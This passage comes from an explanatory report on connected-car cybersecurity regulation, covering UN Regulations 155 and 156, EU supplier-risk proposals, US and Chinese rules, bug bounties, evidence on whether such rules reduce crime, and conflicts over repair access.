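Cybersecurity was also new to some of the officials. Before the regulation took effect, minutes of the UN working party, also on GlobalAutoRegs, described it as "a rather new matter for some members of the community". The regulation now requires approval authorities to have staff with cybersecurity skills.

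### Updates until the last car is scrapped

Regulation 156 requires a separate certificate for the way a manufacturer handles updates. According to SecureWorld, a company can meet Regulation 155 without meeting Regulation 156. The car itself must also restore the old software if an update fails, start an update only when it has enough power to finish, and inform the user about the update, according to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021).

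An update that affects an approved function, such as steering, needs a new approval first. Zastrow (2021), of Stellantis, writes that approved steering software carries an identification number that changes with each new approval, for example from 0023 to 0024. An inspector at the car's regular roadworthiness test can then check whether the installed version is authorised. This check catches unauthorised software but does not show whether the authorised version is secure.

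On paper, Regulation 155 also solves the problem of manufacturers ending support after a few years, because its duties continue until no car of that type is in use. But the manufacturer and the authority are only required to keep the approval documents for ten years after production ends, and the text of Regulation 156 on Lexploria sets the same period. If the last cars built survive for 14 years, the British average, investigators could lack those documents for the last four years.

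In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party what legal basis there is for duties that continue after production ends, and who keeps cars safe if their manufacturer closes. Owners of Fisker electric cars faced this problem after the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, and they formed an association to keep their cars and software working. Regulators could require manufacturers to deposit their source code and software-update keys with a trustee, but thieves and foreign governments would then have a reason to attack the trustee.

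### Where type approval falls short

The NIS Cooperation Group concluded in January 2026 that type approval addresses many of the 14 top risks to connected vehicles, provided manufacturers apply the rules properly. It considered the risk from suppliers under state pressure the main exception.

Regulators had not treated the manufacturer as a possible attacker, much as some engineers had overlooked the owner. Type approval relies on the manufacturer to assess the risks, monitor the cars and check the content of its own updates. That is reasonable if the manufacturer wants a secure car, but not if its government has ordered it to add a hidden function. The group also thought that the organisations that carry out type approval lack the resources to deal with state-backed threats.

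Two other gaps, in data exports and public charging, lie largely outside the car. EU privacy law restricts exports of personal data, but traffic flows and technical measurements can fall outside it, and no comprehensive framework covers their transfer abroad. On charging, the group cites a study of 235 fast-charging systems in four European countries that found only 12% used the standard encryption that protects ordinary websites. The group urged charging companies to quickly apply the security measures in a separate EU law that covers them.

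### The recommendations and what followed

The group made 16 non-binding recommendations. In the most important one, it asks the European Commission and member states to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for controls, communication links and decision-making systems that can receive remote updates. It also asks member states to encourage using several suppliers instead of one, and manufacturers to strengthen their cloud systems.

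On 20 January 2026, the Commission had already proposed a legal basis for action against suppliers in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Its draft would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks and exclude suppliers tied to them from critical infrastructure. By the end of November, member states had dropped that power, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU would keep the power to ban equipment from individual companies.

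The draft gives mobile phone networks up to 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' parts from key equipment. Neither account mentions such a deadline for cars. The Commission says the group will review progress on its general guidance for suppliers after a year, which means early 2027.

Some politicians want faster action. On 4 November 2026, 14 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether cars from the Chinese manufacturer BYD are a security threat, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). They cited a Chinese law that requires companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. BYD replied that nobody can remotely access its European data from China. If true, that answers the worry about spying but not the worry about a malicious update. The Commission usually takes six weeks to respond,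 so its answer was not yet due in early December.

### American and Chinese rules

To address the risk of coerced suppliers, the US Commerce Department completed a rule in January 2025 that bans passenger cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, July 2026) reports that proposed legislation would add ownership thresholds, which could affect car makers with headquarters outside China.

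The American rule depends on who made a part and doesn't require anyone to test it. It will eventually exclude cars with Chinese modems, however well made, but a car with a badly secured back end can still comply. European type approval requires an examination of security but not of the supplier's motives.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also specifies technical requirements for the car and methods for testing them, which makes results easier to compare between manufacturers. However, a fixed list of tests becomes outdated as attackers find new methods.

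### Analysing safety and security together

Rules can make a company employ both safety and security engineers, but the two groups still have to find each other's mistakes. For example, a car should unlock its doors after a crash so that rescuers can reach the people inside. A safety engineer worried about the doors staying locked might let any crash signal unlock them, while a security engineer worried about false signals might require an authentication check that could fail in a damaged car. Together they might choose a separate wire from the airbag's control unit, because it works without the main network and outsiders have no way to send a signal over it.

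In 2015 Georg Macher and colleagues measured what such an analysis adds for a car's battery management system. They found 52 hazardous situations with an ordinary safety analysis, then used the STRIDE checklist to look for deliberate threats and found 37, of which 18 could affect safety. The safety analysis alone had missed these 18, which increased the number of hazardous situations by about a third. The researchers were testing their own method on one system, and they did not measure whether it prevented accidents or attacks.

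Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. To help prevent this, each supplier can write down its interface assumptions, meaning what its part needs and what it can send. The manufacturer can then spot mismatches before the suppliers build anything.

The manufacturer still has to test whether the suppliers did what they agreed to do. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software supplied figures in imperial units, although the written interface specification required metric ones. Nobody seems to have measured how many security flaws written assumptions prevent in vehicles.

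Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider interactions between parts and with outside systems. In April 2026, British officials pointed out that it makes manufacturers manage risks from suppliers but not from customers, such as companies that operate robotaxis. An intruder in an operator's control room could send unauthorised requests to its cars. The officials proposed that manufacturers tell operators the minimum security their workstations need.

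### Letting outsiders look for flaws

A disclosure programme tells researchers where to report a flaw and usually promises not to sue them for finding it. Some companies also pay rewards. The best data on these rewards come from web browsers. In 2013 Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner reported that Google's Chrome programme had paid 501 rewards totalling about $580,000 over three years, an average of less than $1,200 each. Rewarded reports accounted for roughly a quarter of the flaws Google fixed in Chrome during that time. One security engineer's annual salary would cover dozens of such rewards.

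Car parts are harder to get than browsers, and public hacking contests help security researchers by supplying the equipment. At Pwn2Own Automotive, held in Tokyo each January, participants demonstrated 49 previously unknown flaws in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 76 in 2026. The organisers report the flaws privately to the manufacturers and give them time to fix them before publishing details. As with other counts of reported flaws, the rise in 2026 doesn't show that products got worse.

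Outside researchers can also test a car across its parts, regardless of who supplied them. The NIS Cooperation Group describes a 2023 demonstration in which researchers started from a popular car's Bluetooth connection and went through several components to reach its internal network. Testing those components separately could easily have missed this route.

Companies learn less from each other's incidents. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers report attacks to their approval authority but not to their competitors. Suppose 15 manufacturers use the same telematics unit and each sees two unexplained faults a year. Each company might dismiss its two as chance, but an analyst who saw all 30 would investigate. The American car industry has had a body for sharing such information since 2015, but apparently no one has published an estimate of how many attacks it has prevented. The NIS Cooperation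 Group asked EU governments only to "consider" sharing information on vehicle incidents.

### Whether regulation reduces crime

The strongest evidence that vehicle security rules can work comes from a much older device, the immobiliser, which the EU made compulsory in new cars from 1998. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared thefts in the Netherlands of cars built before and after the change. They estimated that the rule cut car theft by at least 40% between 1995 and 2008, even after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Preventing each theft cost about €1,500, far less than the harm a theft does.

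That rule was easy to evaluate because it required one device, an inspector could see whether a car had it, and police counted the thefts. Regulation 155 is harder to evaluate because it requires a process whose results vary between companies, and successful attacks on cars' networks are rare or go unnoticed. Published information on the regulation mostly concerns compliance, such as who holds a certificate. Even the NIS Cooperation Group, three and a half years after the regulation first applied, judged its coverage from the text and experts' opinions, not from tests of approved cars.

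### Cost and withdrawn models

Some manufacturers stopped selling older models in the EU rather than adapt them. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan there in 2024 but continued to sell it elsewhere, and Volkswagen ended production of its small Up. The regulation has an easier route for older designs whose manufacturers couldn't have followed the certified process during development. They may show instead that they considered security adequately.

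Manufacturers withdrew these cars because updating them would have cost more than the remaining sales were worth, which doesn't prove that the cars were insecure. If new electronics cost €20 million to develop, they add €100 to the cost of each car if the manufacturer sells another 200,000, but €4,000 if it sells another 5,000. The rule therefore affects old and rare models most. Buyers lost some choice, but a permanent exemption would have rewarded manufacturers for continuing to sell cars with old electronics.

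Companies could also weaken future rules by objecting to their cost. DGAP (2025), a German foreign policy think tank, warned that companies may argue strict supply-chain security makes them less competitive, as they did when they helped weaken a German law on human rights in supply chains.

The complaint about paperwork is partly justified, since an authority that asks for a security assessment of every device in a van learns little from most of the assessments. In May 2026, a UN task force proposed exempting ordinary equipment that connects to a vehicle only for power, such as a fridge in a converted van. Such exemptions would leave more time for testing riskier connections.

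### Security rules as trade barriers

China has objected to the EU's plans since they appeared. In January 2026 its foreign ministry said the plans lacked a factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). In June China told the World Trade Organization that the draft broke trade rules, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

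The objection is partly fair, since Ruter's bus tests showed what a Chinese manufacturer could do, not that any had done it. Regulators could avoid discrimination by limiting every supplier's access in the same way, for instance by delaying updates, as Ruter planned to do.

Applying the same limits to every supplier would not stop well-hidden sabotage. To guard against that, a government has to decide which suppliers it trusts, and a supplier's home country is relevant to the decision. The case for banning suppliers by country is strongest for parts that can control many vehicles at once and weakest for parts with no remote connection.

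### Locked cars and independent garages

A manufacturer can protect a car's internal network by restricting who may connect to it, but independent garages need that connection for repairs. After the Jeep recall, Fiat Chrysler fitted later models with a gateway that blocked many diagnostic functions unless the garage registered and paid. Two repair companies sued in Germany. In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that manufacturers may not add such conditions to the access that EU law guarantees. Regulation 155 doesn't override that guarantee, because it expressly leaves laws on authorised access to vehicles in force.

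American officials faced the same conflict over remote access. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law that gave owners and independent garages open access to data from connected cars. In June 2023, the federal safety regulator told manufacturers not to comply, because an attacker could use such a connection to control steering or brakes remotely. Two months later, it accepted a version that works only at short range, such as over Bluetooth.

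Short-range access suits most repairs, since the mechanic is standing next to the car, and it prevents one intruder from reaching a whole fleet. A thief can also get close to the car, so the car still needs to authenticate the garage's equipment. Manufacturers could let any garage read fault codes and require individual credentials only for changes to brakes, keys or software. An independent body would have to issue those credentials, because manufacturers could otherwise use them to keep competitors out.
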